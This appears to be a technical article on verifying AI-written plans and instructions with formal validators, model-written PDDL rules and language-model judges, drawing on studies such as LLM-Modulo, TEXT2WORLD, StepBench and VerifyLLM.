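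Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general version of this in 2024, called LLM-Modulo. It uses the language model to generate good guesses and relies on external checkers for the guarantee, so the guarantee holds however weak the model is.

But a weak model may never produce a plan that passes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a loop of up to five rounds in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, using VAL as part of the checker. On block stacking, the share of problems solved rose from 35.5% to 69.5% for GPT-4o, from 54.8% to 83.5% for Claude 3.5, and from 99.1% to 100% for DeepSeek-R1.

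The version with the feedback loop also described the problems in English, which accounts for some of this gain. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added feedback to a version that already had the English descriptions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each gained 14.5 points. Even that overstates the effect of checking preconditions, because the feedback also covered misnamed objects and plans that seemed to be heading for the wrong goal. The two experiments also don't match perfectly, since GPT-4o scored 35.5% without any help in one and 53.3% in the other.

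The researchers also tested a version of the puzzles called Mystery, which replaces meaningful terms such as "pick-up" with arbitrary symbols. With feedback, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 43.3% to 65.5%, but GPT-4o only improved from 0% to 3.8%. The renaming doesn't affect VAL, which would correctly reject the other 96% of GPT-4o's plans. This would protect an overseer from bad plans but leave almost no good ones to use.

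### Correcting the first error

In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) tested how much it helps to show a model its first error and what was possible at that point.

In their method, a model first attempts practice problems, such as solving a maze. A simulator finds the first impossible move in each attempt. If the model walked into a wall from square (3,4), the simulator works out which moves were possible there, perhaps only north and south, and a program adds this to the prompt as an example. In some domains, the method also corrects the first move that was possible but wasteful. After 60 practice problems, the researchers stop changing the prompt and test it on new problems.

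On a small two-room grid, these corrections raised the share of DeepSeek V3's plans that were executable from 40% to 89%. The best competing method reached 59%. About 2,000 characters of corrections worked better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems. A complete solution includes many moves the model would have got right anyway, and it doesn't show which moves the walls rule out.

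Which error was corrected mattered most when the model had no map of the maze. In tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, correcting the first error led to success on 30% of new mazes, compared with 18% for correcting the last error and 8% for adding correct examples from random positions. Correcting every error did about as well as correcting the first, at 28%. With a map, the gaps were smaller. Correcting the first error led to 57% success, and adding the random examples led to 51%. Kumar and Cohen point out that later errors may follow from the first.

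The corrections don't have to be perfect to help. When the researchers corrupted half of them at random, success on the mazes with a map fell from 55% to 35%. That was still above the 19% the same model achieved with ordinary step-by-step prompting and no corrections.

However, correcting rule violations in the plans left other errors behind. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, the corrections raised the share of executable plans from 19% to 46%, but the share that succeeded rose only from 13% to 20%. Before the corrections, 81 of 87 failed plans had an impossible step, so a check on preconditions would have caught 93% of them. Afterwards it would have caught 54 of 80, or 68%. The check misses plans that fail even though every step is allowed, such as a plan that pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. The same shift away from impossible steps may help explain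 why coverage is lower for stronger models.

The simulator doesn't run when the model is given a new problem. More than half of the Sokoban plans still broke a rule after the corrections, and the method wouldn't warn an overseer about them. Anyone relying on the plans would still need a validator for new problems.

### Does the check need a formal domain?

All of these results come from domains that somebody had already described with formal rules. Most procedures that people ask language models to write have no such description, so it is unclear how much the results matter in practice.

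A more awkward form of this objection is that where formal rules and a formal goal exist, a conventional planner can often write the plan itself. In Goebel and Zips's tests, Fast Downward solved 91 of the 93 problems, and every step of its plans was executable. The best language models solved 59. Today's models would do better, but using a language model and a validator still seems a roundabout way to solve a problem that is already in PDDL.

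A gate needs much less than a planner, which must have a formal goal and a formal description of the starting state. SAGE's gate has no formal goal, and it updates its record of the room's state from the actions in the plan. It needs only the preconditions and effects of a fixed set of actions, which a robot's designers mostly know already. The user can make the request in ordinary English, and the language model interprets it.

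Some evidence suggests that this division of labour is useful. Bui and colleagues compared SAGE with a version of SayCan, another published method, and with LLM+P, in which a language model translates the request into PDDL and a conventional planner finds the plan. The plans from LLM+P and SayCan were executable but dealt with only 61% to 77% of the objects that the tasks involved, compared with 87% to 88% for SAGE. LLM+P's translation may have left out part of the request, so that the planner solved an easier problem than the user had in mind.

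This reply works well for robots and other systems with a short list of possible actions. It is much less convincing for a recipe or a guide to selling a flat, where the writer can put anything into a step and nobody has listed the preconditions. Kumar and Cohen say their results don't establish whether the method transfers to open-ended tasks with ambiguous states or preconditions.

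## Where do the rules come from, and what goes wrong when they are mistaken?

Whoever writes the missing rules for a recipe or a how-to guide may make mistakes, and the validator's report looks the same whether the rules are right or wrong.

### Four ways for a rule to be wrong

A rule can require too much or too little, and it can list too many or too few results. Each example below changes one entry in the rules for making tea.

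| Mistake | Altered rule | What the validator does |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Pouring also requires a tea bag in the cup | Flags sound instructions that pour the water first and add the bag afterwards |
| Missing precondition | Pouring no longer requires boiling water | Passes instructions that never boil the water |
| Missing effect | Boiling no longer makes "the water is boiling" true | Flags the pouring step in the correct six-step procedure |
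| Spurious effect | Pouring also makes "a tea bag is in the cup" true | Passes instructions that forget the tea bag |

The missing effect is the most confusing of these for a reviewer, because the validator flags the pouring step even though that step and its rule are correct. The mistake is in the rule for boiling, two steps earlier.

Steps can also make facts false, and mistakes in these effects usually have the opposite consequences. If the rule for pouring no longer empties the kettle, the validator passes instructions that pour a second cup from an empty kettle. But the result depends on whether a later step or the goal needs the fact to be true or false. If the rule for taking out the bag no longer removes it, the final state never meets the goal, and the validator rejects good instructions.

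Someone who investigates a false alarm may find the bad rule that caused it. But a precondition missing from a rule produces no flag, so nobody has a reason to look. If people correct rules only when someone complains, the rules will probably become too loose over time.

### Mistakes outside the rules

A plan can fail even when its rules are correct, because the facts it starts from are wrong. Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, had language models explore simulated houses and describe them in PDDL. One description put a wine bottle in a cabinet, although the model had never observed a wine bottle. A planning program then produced a plan that was valid under that description but failed in the house. When rewriting the file, some models also left out rooms they had already visited.

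The opposite mistake is to leave a fact out. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem in which the package, truck and destination are all correct, but the file omits the connection between two locations. A validator would therefore reject a good delivery plan.

The other source of trouble is translating a procedure's words into formal steps. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gives models planning puzzles in English with extra constraints, such as never unlocking a green door. If a model's answer contains an action that the program doesn't recognise, the program substitutes the closest known action by edit distance, the number of letters inserted, deleted or changed to turn one name into the other. A validator checks the plan only after this substitution.

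This is reasonable in a benchmark, where a misspelt action shouldn't count as a failure to plan, but words with similar spellings can have opposite meanings. Suppose the known actions included "lock" and "open", and a plan said "unlock". Because "unlock" is two letters away from "lock" and six from "open", the validator would read it as "lock" and check the opposite of what the plan said. An overseer would do better with a program that reports unknown steps and leaves a person to interpret them.

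### Experts, recordings and language models

Rules have traditionally come from people who know both the subject and PDDL, and such people are scarce. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) describe the reliance on specialists as a major bottleneck in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, their survey of about 80 papers on using language models to build planning models. The experts' big advantage is that they can supply conditions that no recording shows, such as a legal waiting period.

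Recordings of past actions are a second source. SAGE's designers inferred most of their robot's rules from logs that included failures, and Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *UniDomain*, did something similar with 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. Their method works as follows:

1. A program picks out key frames from peaks and troughs in the brightness of the video.
2. A model that reads both images and text compares each key frame with the next, names the action, and proposes its preconditions and effects.
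3. A language model tidies up the result and writes five test problems of increasing difficulty.
4. A planning program tries to solve them, and must solve at least three.
5. Another language model reads the plan for the hardest solvable problem and looks for violations of common sense, such as stacking an object on itself.

If the rules fail either test, the models revise them, and after five unsuccessful rounds the program throws them away.

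These tests are necessary because a video of a robot lifting a cup shows which facts held beforehand but not which of them the lift required, so the model's choice of preconditions is a guess. For example, the robot's hand was empty and the cup was upright, but perhaps only the empty hand is a precondition.

When the language model writes the test problems, Ye and colleagues give it the list of possible facts but not the rules for actions, so that it can't write problems that compensate for mistakes in the rules. Even so, trying to solve the problems mainly detects rules that are too strict, since looser rules make a problem easier to solve. The model that reads the plan has to detect rules that are too loose.

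The finished collection contains 3,137 actions. To prepare for a particular kind of task, the system merges actions that do the same job, and the merged action keeps all the preconditions and effects of both. This protects against losing a precondition, but it also keeps any preconditions that were too strict and any spurious effects. On 100 new tasks, plans made with these rules succeeded up to 58% more often than those of the best competing methods. This is good evidence that the rules help a robot plan, but Ye and colleagues did not measure how many bad plans the rules would reject.

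Language models can also write rules from a description alone. This takes the least effort of any source, and it is the only one that could plausibly keep up with the number of procedures models write.

### How good are model-written rules?

In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models English descriptions of 101 domains and compared the rules the models wrote with the original rules. The descriptions named the facts and actions but deliberately left out the preconditions and effects. According to one description, a robot can unlock a door with a key of a specific shape. The original rule has ten preconditions, including that the robot is holding the key, the key matches the lock, and the robot is next to the door.

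The F1 score for preconditions combines the share of the model's preconditions that were right with the share of the right preconditions that it included. Without worked examples, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.6 out of 100 on preconditions and 58.8 on effects. Its unreadable files, 28% of the total, evidently counted as zero. After three chances to correct the syntax, 89% of its files were readable and its scores rose to 65.0 and 67.3, so the readable files averaged about 73 on preconditions.

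Worked examples helped some models a great deal. With two examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on preconditions rose from 44.0 to 71.3 after syntax corrections. Hu and colleagues reviewed this model's mistakes by hand and found that most came from leaving out necessary preconditions or effects, while nearly 10% of cases had both missing and superfluous parts. A validator using these rules would therefore miss errors and raise false alarms, sometimes in the same domain.

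In a study by Hu and colleagues, a language model was barely better than guessing at finding such mistakes. People and the model independently judged rules written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's verdict was right 55% of the time, and it detected 45% of the faulty domains. Together with the reported precision of 56.2%, these figures imply that half of the domains were faulty and that the model also flagged about 35% of the sound ones. The models in this study are old, and newer ones do much better at a related task described below.

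#### A solvable problem can still be the wrong problem

Even with correct rules, somebody still has to write the file that contains the initial state and the goal. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested only this step in *Planetarium*. They supplied the rules for three simple domains, described a problem in English, and asked for the problem file.

A correct answer can take many forms. If the goal is a tower of three blocks, the blocks can be in any order. The researchers' program therefore turns the model's file and a reference file into graphs of objects and relations, fills in any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match.

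Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were readable and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% were correct, so about three quarters of the solvable files were wrong.

The gap overstates how badly GPT-4o misread the English, because many errors were about format. The model kept adding object types to domains that had none, and its accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, still uses these figures to describe the problem and points out that new domains have no reference answers to compare with. An overseer can easily check whether a file is solvable but usually has no such test for whether it is correct.

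#### Bad rules can survive a successful run

Gong and colleagues had a better test because their simulated houses could reveal mistakes. In their system, PDDLego+, a language model writes both the rules and the problem file, a planning program searches for a plan, and the simulator carries it out. If there is no plan, or if an action fails in the simulator, the model gets the error message and revises its files.

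In a game where the agent searches a house for a coin, the system found the coin in 86% of trials with the model o3-mini, compared with 52% when the model chose actions directly. But when the researchers inspected ten rule files from successful runs, only three were complete. Five omitted the agent's current room from the rule for opening a door, and two had a rule for moving that did not account for closed doors.

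Nothing in those runs had exposed the mistakes. A rule for moving that ignores closed doors does no harm if the plan happens to open every door first. A tea rule with no precondition about boiling will pass every good tea recipe, and the mistake only matters when a recipe doesn't boil the water first.

The mistakes seemed to make success less likely when the researchers reused the files in new trials. Runs succeeded 20 times out of 30 with a complete file and 28 times out of 70 with a faulty one. This comparison is weak because only three files were complete, and Gong and colleagues say the gap was smaller than they had expected.

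They also examined 27 unresolved errors from failed runs in a harder household game. About a third were syntax errors, and another third were wrong preconditions or effects. The rest, the largest group, were in the problem file, including impossible goals and invented facts.

### Repairing the files

If a planning program can't find a solution, its error messages may help a model fix the problem file. Jiang and colleagues tried this with up to five rounds of repair. They kept the rules fixed and had models write only the objects, initial facts and goal.

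The repairs themselves added little. For Llama 3.1 8B, further training on examples raised the share of readable files that were solvable from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the repair loop then raised it to 80.7%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the loop added about eight points, but this only made up for what the model had lost in the further training.

A loop like this also reacts only when a problem has no solution. If the file makes the task too easy, perhaps by wrongly listing a kettle as full, the planner finds a plan and nobody looks further. The loop could even introduce a mistake. If the only bridge to a town really is closed, adding a road to the file would make the delivery problem solvable but inaccurate.

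#### Testing rules on known plans

A more informative test is to run plans that are known to work. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) did this with model-written rules for eight domains, some invented for the study. VAL ran up to ten valid plans against the rules. Whenever a plan failed, the model could receive the error and try again.

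To score the results, the researchers compared plans in both directions. Let *P* be a set of plans that are valid under the true rules, and *P*′ a set that are valid under the model's rules. The score for a problem is

½ × (share of *P* that the model's rules accept + share of *P*′ that the true rules accept)

If the first share is low, the model's rules are too strict, so a validator using them would raise false alarms. If the second is low, the rules are too loose, and the validator would miss errors.

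Without feedback, gpt-5-mini averaged 54%. With feedback from valid plans, it reached 64% to 68%. Feedback from *landmarks* did slightly better, at 71% to 72%. A landmark is a set of actions, and every valid plan must include at least one of them. For example, every valid plan for making tea from a cold start has to include boiling the water. If a planning program can use the model's rules to make tea without boiling anything, the rules are wrong.

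Landmarks may have helped because they can expose rules that are too loose. A valid plan can reveal a precondition that is too strict, because the plan fails when it should work, but it can't reveal a missing precondition. The advantage of landmarks was less consistent with the other two models in the study.

Perfect scores remained uncommon. Gpt-5-mini got 17 of them in 160 runs without feedback and 27 to 35 with it, depending on the method. When the researchers combined both kinds of feedback with a search over possible revisions, every domain had at least one perfect run. But they could recognise those runs only because they had the true rules to compare them with.

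#### Passing every test does not identify the right rules

The next step is to add plans that should fail. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, used both kinds of plan on 12 domains in which other researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. The task was to find and undo the changes.

They compared language models with an existing program that looks for the smallest set of repairs satisfying all the tests. The tests require every good plan to work and every bad plan to fail at a specified step.

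| Method | Match with the true repairs (F1) | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest-repair program | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the test plans | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The program passes every test by design, yet it found only 41% of the true repairs. For example, suppose the tea rule for pouring has lost its precondition that the water is boiling. The tests are a good plan that boils the water, adds the bag and pours, and a bad plan that fills the kettle and pours straight away, which should fail at pouring. Requiring boiling water would satisfy both tests, but so would requiring a tea bag in the cup, so the program has no basis for choosing the correct repair.

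A language model does, because it can use the meaning of "pour" and "boiling". This ability has improved quickly. At default settings, the best 2025 model scored 0.53 and the best 2026 model scored 0.85. But the models' repairs didn't reliably pass the tests, and in one domain both models in the table passed only 6%. The models may also have seen these public domains in training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest having a language model rank the possible repairs and a program enforce the tests, which seems sensible, though they haven't built it yet.

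### When one model writes both the procedure and the rules

The most convenient arrangement is to ask the same model for a procedure and for the rules to check it against. The instructions for selling a share of a flat, for example, left out the co-owners' 30 days to make an offer. A model that doesn't know about this waiting period will omit it from both the instructions and the preconditions for the sale. The validator, working correctly, will then pass the procedure because every step obeys the rules.

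Suppose the model omits such a condition from one procedure in ten, and whoever writes the rules also omits it one time in ten. If the two omissions are independent, they coincide in one procedure in a hundred, and the check catches nine out of ten faulty procedures. If the same gap in knowledge causes both, the check may catch none.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes tools for AI-assisted research in economic theory, gives the same warning about a flawed lemma that both the proposing model and the checking model accept. *Verification Mirage* (2026) offers some direct evidence from questions about medical images. Models judged wrong answers from six models without knowing which model had written them. Even after allowing for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing the errors were, a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced it itself.

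The check can still be useful when the same model writes both the rules and the procedure. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct ones. This measure also counts correct steps that a model approved, so it doesn't show how many of its own errors a model catches. Still, a model that forgot the waiting period while writing instructions might remember it when asked what a sale requires. Neither study tested rules for procedures, so it is unknown how much a model's errors in the rules would overlap with its errors in the procedure.

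### Three ways to reduce shared errors

One defence is to test the rules on procedures from elsewhere. For making tea, these could be recipes that people have used successfully and copies spoiled by deleting a step. The spoiled copies are essential because good recipes can't reveal a missing precondition. The rule writer also shouldn't see all of the tests. Oswald and colleagues scored their models on problems not used for feedback, and most rules still fell short. However, somebody has to think of the relevant failure. If nobody involved knows about the waiting period, no test will cover it.

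A second defence is to have another model write the rules. The results on medical images suggest this should help, because a different model is less likely to accept the first one's mistakes. But *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers, found that checkers caught fewer errors as the writers became more capable. Weaker writers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. A second model may therefore help least with the strongest models. Two models that learned from similar text may also have the same gaps.

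Tantakoun and colleagues recommend generating several candidate sets of rules instead of relying on one. An overseer could check a procedure against each set and investigate wherever the results differ. This would help find doubtful rules, but it wouldn't help if every set had the same mistake.

The third defence is for an expert to review only the rules. This can be much cheaper than reading the procedures, because one set of rules covers many of them. Chang and colleagues' annotation budget implies a cost of $6 a procedure, so having a person read 1,000 plans for a household robot would cost $6,000. SAGE had only 16 rules for such a robot.

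How the expert reviews the rules may matter too. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a model judged solutions to hard mathematics problems, either as a whole or one proposed error at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. If people are similar, it is better to ask a reviewer "Does pouring require a tea bag in the cup?" than "Are these rules right?" But specific questions cover only the errors that somebody thought to propose, and a missing precondition is easy to overlook.

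Reviewing the rules also does not catch mistakes in the initial state or the translation of each procedure, and the work of looking for those mistakes grows with the number of procedures.

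## Can instructions in ordinary language be checked without formal rules?

An overseer can ask a language model what is wrong with a procedure, without writing formal rules or translating the steps into PDDL. But the check then depends on the model's knowledge of the subject, such as kettles or property law, and a reviewer can't inspect that knowledge rule by rule.

In tests against human readers, judges of this kind flagged 80% to 87% of the procedures with serious errors and 15% to 19% of the sound ones, but they had a correct version of each procedure for comparison. Judging the text alone is harder, and there is less evidence about how well it works.

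### Why everyday instructions resist formal rules

People leave out steps that a reader will fill in. Chang and colleagues' guidelines for their judges describe two sets of instructions for packing a parcel, only one of which includes removing old labels. The guidelines treat both as acceptable because the box may be new. A plan validator with the precondition "no old labels on the box" would flag the shorter version unless somebody had listed the box as new in the initial state.

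The order of steps is often flexible too. In one reference procedure, for stamping a picture in a Bible, the first step is peeling the stamp off its plastic sheet, and protecting the pages comes later. Three models put the page protection first, and How2Judge passed all three versions. Formal rules can allow for this, because a precondition fixes the order of two steps only when one needs the other, but somebody has to work out which steps depend on which.

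Ordinary words may also lack an agreed meaning. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on planning trips with a set number of days in each city. The benchmark's answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure, so an itinerary that is right under one interpretation can be wrong under the other.

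Chang and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by excluding instructions for using websites and apps, where each step depends on what the screen shows, and lists of tips that readers can follow in any order. Their results therefore describe instructions that are relatively easy to judge.

### What a judge can find in the text alone

How2Judge's prompt instructs it to judge from the goal and a reference procedure, using as little outside knowledge as possible. Because it relies on a reference, this is not an internal check, and it works only when someone already has a good procedure for the same goal. An overseer who has one could often use that procedure instead of the machine-written one.

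Chang and colleagues define a critical failure as an omission, an extra action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or another deviation from the reference. The deviation must be bad enough to keep someone from achieving the goal or to make the text unusable as instructions. The table sorts most of the types of failure in their guidelines by whether a judge could find them without the reference.

| Kind of failure | Example from the guidelines | Could the text alone reveal it? |
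|---|---|---|
| Two steps conflict | Five equal boards, later stacked by size | Yes |
| A step conflicts with the goal | The goal calls for an oven, but the cook uses only the hob | Yes, if the judge sees the goal |
| Needless repetition | A treatment for head lice has the same shampooing step twice | The repetition, but not whether it is a mistake |
| Severe vagueness | Accident investigators should "get the basic facts" | Often |
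| Step in the wrong place | A chemist adds the drying agent before heating instead of at the end | Only to a judge who knows chemistry |
| Missing action | The owner never praises the dog during house-training | Only to a judge who knows about dogs |
| Wrong quantity | Lentils soak for 30 minutes instead of eight hours | Only to a judge who knows about lentils |

The last three rows include the unmet preconditions that a plan validator would look for. In each case the text omits a fact the judge needs, so the judge has to know it already or get it from a reference. But a reference can also mislead. Many cooks don't soak red lentils at all, so a judge without the reference might correctly accept the 30-minute soak.

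Chang and colleagues examined model-written procedures and mostly found missing actions, missing or wrong quantities, unsafe or invalid actions, and contradictions between steps. Only the contradictions are reliably visible in the text. The researchers didn't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so their study can't show what share of failures a text-only check would catch.

Judges can detect vague instructions, but they don't always treat them the same way. One task was to copy and repair a ring of DNA, which requires heating and cooling it in a set pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro's procedure included running a program "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair", which How2Judge flagged for giving no times or temperatures. Claude Opus 4.5's procedure used "appropriate cycling conditions", which doesn't give any either, but How2Judge passed it.

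### How far people agree about failures

A judge can only be as accurate as the human verdicts used to score it, and people often disagree about written instructions. Researchers measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means people agree no more often than if they had assigned the same verdicts at random.

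In early trials by Chang and colleagues, annotator agreement (alpha) was only 0.273. Many annotators flagged every difference from the reference, while others missed obvious failures in text that read smoothly. The researchers then added examples to the training, introduced a qualification test and kept the three annotators who did best. On the final 200 procedures, alpha was 0.593 for whether a critical failure existed.

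An alpha of 0.593 means that two annotators disagreed on about 20% of procedures, even after training. The published percentages imply that most annotators saw a failure in 98 of the 200 procedures, close to half. With an even split, two people would disagree 50% of the time by chance, and this alpha puts the actual disagreement at 40.7% of that rate.

They agreed much less about where the first failure was, with an alpha of 0.307. This may be partly because an omission has no definite location. The forgotten tea bag, for example, could have gone in at any of four points. For this reason, Chang and colleagues scored only whether a procedure had a failure. A plan validator can identify the step where a precondition fails, but for ordinary instructions, a judge's claim that "step 4 is wrong" has much weaker support than its claim that something is wrong.

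### How closely judges match people

In *STEPBENCH*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same definition of failure to plans based on articles from the how-to website wikiHow. Their three annotators reached an alpha of 0.612 on 200 plans. Both teams compared the annotators' majority verdict with the verdicts of GPT-5 and of a smaller judge they had trained to imitate it.

| Judge | Human verdicts from | Coverage | False-alarm rate |
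|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chang and colleagues | 83.7% | 17.6% |
| How2Judge | Chang and colleagues | 79.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | Rahmani and colleagues | 87.1% | 16.2% |
| StepEval | Rahmani and colleagues | 80.2% | 15.2% |

GPT-5 agreed with the majority of annotators on 83% of Chang and colleagues' procedures, nearly as often as individual annotators agreed with the others (85% to 88%). But the researchers had removed procedures that needed specialist knowledge, because the annotators were not specialists. The figures may therefore not hold for legal or electrical work, where an overseer would probably most want help.

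The false-alarm rate also seems to depend on which model wrote the plans. StepEval passed 92.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, but if it flagged 15.2% of sound plans from every model, it would pass only about 85% of even a perfect planner's plans. The 15.2% estimate comes from only 99 sound plans, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, an overseer should measure false alarms on plans from the model in use.

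Some judges are also far stricter than others. On one set of procedures by Qwen3 8B, How2Judge passed 39%, GPT-5 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 20%. Chang and colleagues found that four judges ranked the leading models in the same order, so these differences do little harm when comparing models, but they matter a lot to someone deciding whether to trust one procedure.

Longer answers also seem to score higher with judges. In early experiments, rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when the content stayed the same. Chang and colleagues then asked models for short, single-action steps, but an increase in length equal to 10% of the reference's length still went with roughly 10% to 20% higher odds of passing. Some of the extra words may have been useful detail. The bias is a particular concern because How2Judge also serves as a reward for training models.

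### Finding a wrong step without a reference

Rahmani and colleagues' benchmark, StepBench, includes a test much closer to an internal check. They took 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, with a median of four steps, and replaced one step in each with a plausible one from another procedure in the same category. They gave the model only the title and steps and asked it to identify the wrong step.

In a second test, the model had to put shuffled steps back in order. A third test marked where a step was missing, and the model had to choose that step from four options. The last column below gives the share of the model's own plans that StepEval passed.

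| Model | Found the wrong step | Chose the missing step | Restored the order | Own plans passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.1% | 78.2% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | 73.6% | 63.0% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.3% | 30.5% | 48.6% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.7% | 28.2% | 38.0% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 26.3% | 16.0% | 53.6% |

Guessing would find the wrong step in a four-step procedure about a quarter of the time, and even the weakest model did better than that. But every procedure in the test contained a wrong step, and the prompt told the model to find it, so the model never had to decide whether anything was wrong. An overseer therefore couldn't expect 71% coverage, and the test can't measure false alarms.

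The replacement steps also came from different tasks, so a model could sometimes spot them without tracking the state of the objects involved. For example, a step about bleach might stand out among instructions for washing a jumper even if the model hadn't tracked whether the jumper was wet.

In other respects the test may be too hard, because a replacement might do no harm and some of the original procedures were probably flawed. Rahmani and colleagues asked people about 200 of the procedures after a model had tidied them up, and only 81.5% were judged correct by a majority.

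The missing-step test is more relevant to preconditions, and the smaller models did badly on it. Qwen3 14B chose the right step 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing, even though the prompt marked the gap. A checker reading real instructions would have to notice the gap on its own.

The models probably weren't just remembering wikiHow. On 214 procedures published in 2026, the average score for finding the wrong step was only 0.6 points lower after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. The reordering score fell by 8.3 points, so memory may have helped more on that task, although the newer procedures also differed in other ways.

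#### What happens in longer procedures

GPT-5.6 Sol put 86.8% of two-step procedures in the right order but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. The model could still be just as good at ordering each neighbouring pair of steps in a long procedure as in a short one, because the test requires the whole order to match. If it got each pair right 86.8% of the time, independently, it would get all eight pairs in a nine-step procedure right 0.868⁸ = 32% of the time.

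A measure that gives credit for nearly correct orders fell much less, from 86.8 to 76.6 out of 100. Some of the orders marked wrong would also have worked. For example, a cook can usually either chop the onions or heat the pan first.

Gemini 3 Flash found the wrong step more often in longer procedures, improving from 68.5% on those with four steps to 80.3% on those with nine or more. Qwen3 4B fell from 51.1% on three-step procedures to 42.5% on those with seven or eight, but the success rate of guessing fell further over the same range, from 33% to about 13%, so Qwen's lead over guessing grew. More steps may make a procedure's purpose clearer and a wrong step easier to recognise. However, the longer procedures also covered different tasks, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

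Sound procedures get harder to write as they get longer. In the study by Chang and colleagues, each additional step cut the odds of a procedure passing How2Judge by about 15% for GPT-5 and 26% for Qwen3 8B. A longer text has more places for an error, but it also gives the judge more to object to.

#### A good score for a model does not certify a plan

Rahmani and colleagues found that models with higher scores on these tests tended to write more valid plans. Across 14 versions of 12 models, Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.96 for reordering and 0.93 for finding the wrong step.

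These correlations could help someone choose a model with little effort, because a program can score both tests without a judge. But they don't show which of a model's plans are good, since a model that finds most wrong steps can still write a bad recipe. The researchers warn against using the comparison to draw conclusions about single procedures.

There are exceptions among models too. Two versions of Qwen3 4B found the wrong step about equally often (49.7% and 49.9%), but 11.2% of one version's plans passed, compared with 57.3% of the other's.

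### Checking plans for household robots

Robot plans are a middle case because their steps are short commands, such as picking up a mug, but researchers can still ask a language model to judge them without writing formal rules. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) gave four models the goal and a list of actions, and asked which actions to remove and what was missing. The actions came from people controlling a simulated robot, so the single-pass results below concern human mistakes.

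Recall is the same as coverage. Precision is the share of flagged actions that really were errors.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Program with fixed rules | 22% | 71% |

A precision of 93% means that 7% of the actions o4-mini flagged were sound. The false-alarm rate is different because it is the share of all sound actions that were flagged. Hariharan and colleagues annotated 1,408 actions. If a fifth of them were errors, o4-mini would have flagged about 225 errors correctly and 17 sound actions by mistake, or only 1.5% of the sound actions. If errors were rarer, the same false-alarm rate would give a lower precision.

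These results are better than those for written instructions, but many of the errors were unnecessary actions that wouldn't stop the task from succeeding, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. The judges also caught contradictions, such as switching off a microwave that was never on. They had more trouble when a person picked something up long before using it, and they sometimes flagged a necessary action because it looked like a repeat. The rule program's poor result isn't evidence against plan validators, which work from a full list of preconditions and effects.

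A second model then revised the plan after each judgement, for up to five rounds. Gemini's recall rose to between 84% and 89%, depending on which model revised the plan, but DeepSeek-R1's did not improve. By the third round, 96.5% of the sequences had stopped changing, but this only means that the judge flagged no more errors, which also happens when it can't detect the ones that remain.

#### VerifyLLM and another pot of tea

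Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, combined a language model with some formal logic. Their example is a robot's plan for making tea. The robot checks a timer, heats the water, gets a cup ready and pours the tea, then sweetens and stirs it, pours a second time and serves. No step puts in a tea bag. The system works as follows:

1. A language model translates the task into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time.
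2. For each action, the model looks at the actions just before and after it, along with the facts named in the formula.
3. It keeps the action, moves it, removes it or adds a missing prerequisite.
4. The system repeats this until the plan stops changing.

For the tea, it adds a tea bag before the pouring and removes the second "pour tea". The corrected plan has no step for taking the bag out.

The formulas contribute little to the system's checking. The formula for a simplified version of the task requires only that the robot eventually heats water, adds tea and serves, so a robot could satisfy it by serving the tea before heating the water. When Grigorev and colleagues removed the formulas from the system, order errors rose only from 9.5 to 9.8 per plan.

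The system was much better at correcting the order of actions than at adding missing ones. For 71 household tasks, the small model Llama 3.2 1B wrote plans with an average of 16.5 order errors and 10.3 missing actions. With Claude as the checker, order errors fell to 9.5, but missing actions fell only to 10.2.

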